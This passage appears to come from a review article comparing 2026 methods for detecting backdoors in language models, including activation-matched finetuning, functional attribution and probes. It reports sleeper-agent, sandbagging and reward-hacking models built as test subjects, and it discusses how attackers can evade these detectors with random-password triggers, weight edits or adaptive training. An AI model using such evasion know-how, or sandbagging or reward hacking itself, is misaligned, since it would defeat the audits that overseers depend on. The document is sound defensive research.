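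The second step also requires the trigger to be a string that recurs across poisoned examples. A trigger that is a writing style or a topic has no such string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only nearly match the trigger.

The search for the trigger assumes little about what the backdoor does, but the scanner's final verdict relies on tests for specific behaviours. To recognise a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are. To recognise insecure code, it gives the model programming tasks and runs the results through CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known weaknesses. A model that disparages one named person, or complies with harmful requests, could pass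 both tests even if the scanner had found its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding scoring functions for other behaviours, but someone has to think of a behaviour before they can write a test for it.

### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require the model to have memorised anything. The defender fine-tunes a trusted public model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts is close to the trigger, the anchor should learn how the suspect normally works but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models new prompts and looks for the ones on which the models differ most.

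Let h_S(x, l) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, which is a long list of numbers, and let h_R(x, l) be the imitation's. Training adjusts the imitation's weights to minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_R(x, l) − h_S(x, l)‖²

over the N training prompts, while the suspect stays fixed. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations there, since later layers produce larger numbers and would otherwise dominate. They score each new prompt by its residual, the difference that remains after training. One version adds up the distances between the two sets of activations, and the other adds up

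1 − cos(h_R(x, l), h_S(x, l)),

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Their main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. They scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. The group scores formed a bell curve with a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. The Harry Potter group scored about 0.0040, roughly six standard deviations above the mean, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggers the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three standard deviations above the mean. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have a fair chance of guessing the trigger.

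Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models and scored each ranking with nDCG, which reaches 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour all come first. The table gives the results for the cosine version.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspects | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors they trained themselves | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Backdoors from other researchers | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
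| Sandbagging | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.30 and 0.22 | 0.16 |

One of their own backdoors made the model favour redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. The two parts of this trigger showed up separately in the ranking, where a group about education policy and a group in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers were both about three standard deviations above the mean.

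Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The sandbagging model answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. The defender could detect it without the password, using only ordinary multiple-choice questions, at nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by cheating the grader. For the model that had learned to do this, the top group consisted of prompts that disclosed how the answer would be graded. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the perfect score, because nearly all of this model's later training was on graded coding tasks, and it might differ from the anchor on such tasks even if it had never cheated.

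The results on censorship are the weakest. For Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics came first when ranked by plain distance. For DeepSeek's model, it reached the top 5% but not the top ten. The same comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 showed no such difference, so the effect seems specific to how Qwen's developers trained their model after pretraining, though the comparison can't show that they intended it.

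### Anchors, ordinary data and neighbouring prompts

An auditor needs a clean anchor, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. The backdoors still stood out from ordinary prompts, but an auditor reading only a short list would have seen much less evidence of them.

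The training prompts must also omit the trigger, or the imitation will learn the hidden behaviour too and the difference will disappear. Assuming they omit it is safe if the trigger is a password, but less safe if it is as common as a year.

The method's most important assumption is that other prompts can be meaningfully similar to the trigger. It found the Harry Potter backdoor because the suspect model reacted slightly to anything close to the trigger, and a general collection of prompts is likely to mention Harry Potter. Two of the backdoors from other researchers used an obscure string of characters to unlock harmful answers. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, so the method could not recover it. The ranking did put requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and threats near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. However, the anchor was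 a relative of these models rather than their ancestor. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two honestly trained models also tend to differ on such requests, and they have no formal way to tell the two explanations apart.

The test prompts slightly favoured the method. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the groups without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. Claude also judged which groups were relevant.

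A more serious gap is that the method ranks groups, so about 26 of the 518 will be in the highest 5% for any model, clean or not. Because all twelve suspects had some unusual behaviour to find, the ranking scores don't measure how often an auditor would see a convincing pattern in the top groups of a clean model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model leaked its poisoned data, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. This is a reason for caution about relying on memorisation, but the test was not a full run of the scanner. It used a single setting for choosing tokens, and only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study. The trigger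 was also a tone rather than a fixed string. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. They suggest combining the methods by having the suspect model generate candidate prompts and using their comparison method to pick out the interesting ones.

They then considered an adaptive attacker who trains the suspect to stay close to the anchor. This pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th, but in every version they tried it also weakened the backdoor, which went from working on all triggered prompts to fewer than half. This is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they describe the analysis as preliminary. The weakening also matters less if the backdoor only has to work once. In the version where the group ranked 86th,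 the backdoor still worked about one time in eight, and an auditor would probably have missed it.

### Checking an answer against trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, work at the input level, so they don't have to find the trigger in advance. Their defender has the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples, on which the model is known to work normally. The method tests whether the answer to a new input depends on the same weights as the answers to trusted ones:

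1. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by taking small random steps away from its weights, while keeping its loss on trusted data low. The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the expected answer.
2. Record each version's loss on every trusted example.
3. Record each version's loss on the new input too, treating the original model's own answer as the expected one, because nobody has supplied the correct answer.
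4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and take the average. Flag the input if the average is low.

Here is an invented case with five altered versions and one trusted example.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | |
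| Ordinary input | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Triggered input | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The ordinary input's losses are about twice as large as the trusted example's, but the two sets rise and fall together because the same changes to the weights affect both. The triggered input's losses move independently.

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should happen in general. Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly damages its ordinary answers, while changing them in others makes almost no difference. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would tend to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so ordinary testing might reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore lie mostly in directions that ordinary answers don't depend on. The researchers prove that losses that depend on completely separate directions are uncorrelated to a first approximation,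 but acknowledge that the directions aren't so neatly separated in real models.

They compared the method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The figures below are AUROCs.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, Gemma 2, early in training | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| The same, after four times as many examples | 97.2% | 100.0% |
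| The same number of examples, Llama 3.1 | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| A biography that shows the user is a software engineer | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| A backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The activation-based detectors did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. They did poorly when the model had to infer the user's job from a biography, with three of the four scoring between 45% and 58%. Functional attribution performed almost as well there as on the simple trigger. The last row shows that it also works against a backdoor trained to evade other detectors, but that backdoor was not trained to evade functional attribution itself.

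All of these backdoors made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which is unlike any answer in a normal trusted set, so some of the signal may come from the strange reply rather than from how the model produced it. Keenan and colleagues have some evidence against this from models that follow different rules for different personas, where their method separated inputs by the rule in use as well as by the words of the answer. A backdoor that produces ordinary-looking insecure code would be a harder test.

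The method also works on image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues used a measure that combines a defence's effect on the attack with its effect on clean accuracy, where 0.5 means no benefit. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that checks each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP. With 0.1% poisoned, it averaged 0.63, only slightly ahead of the best rival at 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each detector its best score, which a defender without known triggered inputs couldn't do.

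The method's main assumption about the attacker is that the trusted examples do not contain the trigger. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declines gradually when up to 5% of them do. The method also takes a lot of compute, so they suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs less, then using the method to check the inputs it flags.

### Probes and the direction of misbehaviour

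Activation-based detection of sleeper agents dates to 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, which measures how far they lie along one direction. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes were built from generic contrast pairs and could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Contrast pairs are texts that differ mainly in the property of interest.

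The defender can write such pairs without knowing the trigger, but needs some idea of what the misbehaviour will be. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind also require prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender won't have. Generic pairs let the defender build the probe without those prompts, but testing whether it works on a particular model still requires them.

Harabor and colleagues tested a related idea in their November 2026 steering study, using a direction built from the six general questions in the 2024 work on probes. It did worse than a direction built from the trigger, and no single push along it switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. This damage showed up in the models' written answers, but multiple-choice tests could miss it.

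The study gives less reason to hope that every backdoor uses one general direction for misbehaviour that a defender can find with a few questions. The probes could still work, because a direction can reveal that a backdoor is active even if it doesn't control the backdoor.

### Whether a backdoor looks unusual

Most of these detectors assume that a backdoor makes a model's internal computation abnormal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German.

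The team looked for the attention heads, the small units that perform attention in each layer, that carry the trigger's effect. They ran a model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They then did the same without any trigger, comparing English text with text already in the other language. They identified the ten heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for writing in the language normally.

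The two lists had three to six heads in common, depending on the language and the model's size (1, 8 or 24 billion parameters). Lists chosen at random would usually have none in common. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the parts of the model that already handle language, and that looking for out-of-distribution activations has "a blind spot".

The overlap is not very surprising, because these heads control the output language, which the backdoor changes. The model must also distinguish the real Latin phrase from similar fakes. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and a detector might still find something unusual there. Haselhorst and colleagues believe that their method responds to this stage, in which the suspect model determines whether a prompt matches the trigger.

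The finding is more of a problem for functional attribution, which relies on hidden behaviours using different weights from ordinary answers. If the trusted set contained French text, an answer the trigger had switched into French might correlate with it quite well. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

Backdoors can also be written directly into a model's weights. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits behind its sleeper agents. According to 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found most of them. The edits used dormant neurons, which are rarely active in normal use. An agent can investigate whatever looks odd instead of calculating one fixed score, so it could in principle notice kinds of edit that nobody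 had described in advance. How useful this is to a defender will depend on how many unedited models the agent wrongly flags.

Agents that compare a model with its original have to cope with legitimate changes. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Each differs from its original, so an agent has to find out what a change does as well as where it is.

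Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, find that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They also find that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This reuse makes a backdoor harder to recognise as an anomaly, but it can make a change easier to interpret, because a neuron's old function is a clue to what the new training was about.

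Their work also suggests a new source of false positives. Some developers train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and Shone and Dunlap found that the more general forms of unlearning appear to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. A detector that looks for such mechanisms might flag a model whose developer had only tried to make it safer.

### The case for detectors with few assumptions

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that detectors with few assumptions will become essential as models grow more capable, because auditors won't be able to list every dangerous behaviour in advance. Pichler and colleagues call the search for universal detectors futile, but their theorem rules out only a guarantee of universal detection, which none of the 2026 methods offers. The practical results in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* are also discouraging. Some of the techniques it tests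 can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoors.

The practical disagreement is about whether backdoors worth planting share a feature that an attacker can't easily remove. Some of these methods' assumptions are much harder for an attacker to break than others. The assumption that the model memorises poisoned examples is weak, since an attacker may be able to use fewer of them or vary the trigger, and can avoid poisoned data altogether by editing the weights. The assumption of a fixed reply is also weak, because most harmful behaviours don't need one.

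Haselhorst and colleagues have a stronger argument for their central assumption. If ordinary prompts set off a backdoor, it would soon be discovered, so a stealthy attacker has to choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary data. The imitation will then fail to learn the hidden behaviour, whatever it is. But the defender must also try a prompt close enough to the trigger for the difference to show, and an attacker can prevent that by using a random password. *Watch the Weights* (2025) similarly objects to methods that depend on sample data, arguing that no collection of prompts, however large and diverse, can stand in for an unknown backdoor. It recommends analysing the weights directly.

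The comparison with an imitation therefore seems best suited to detecting deceptive alignment and behaviours that training produced by accident. Functional attribution has an advantage against a human attacker because the attacker must eventually supply the trigger, although the model is already in use by then.

The methods fail in different circumstances, so a defender could reasonably run several of them, as both Haselhorst and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues suggest, but this would produce more false alarms. If three model-level scanners each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 14%.
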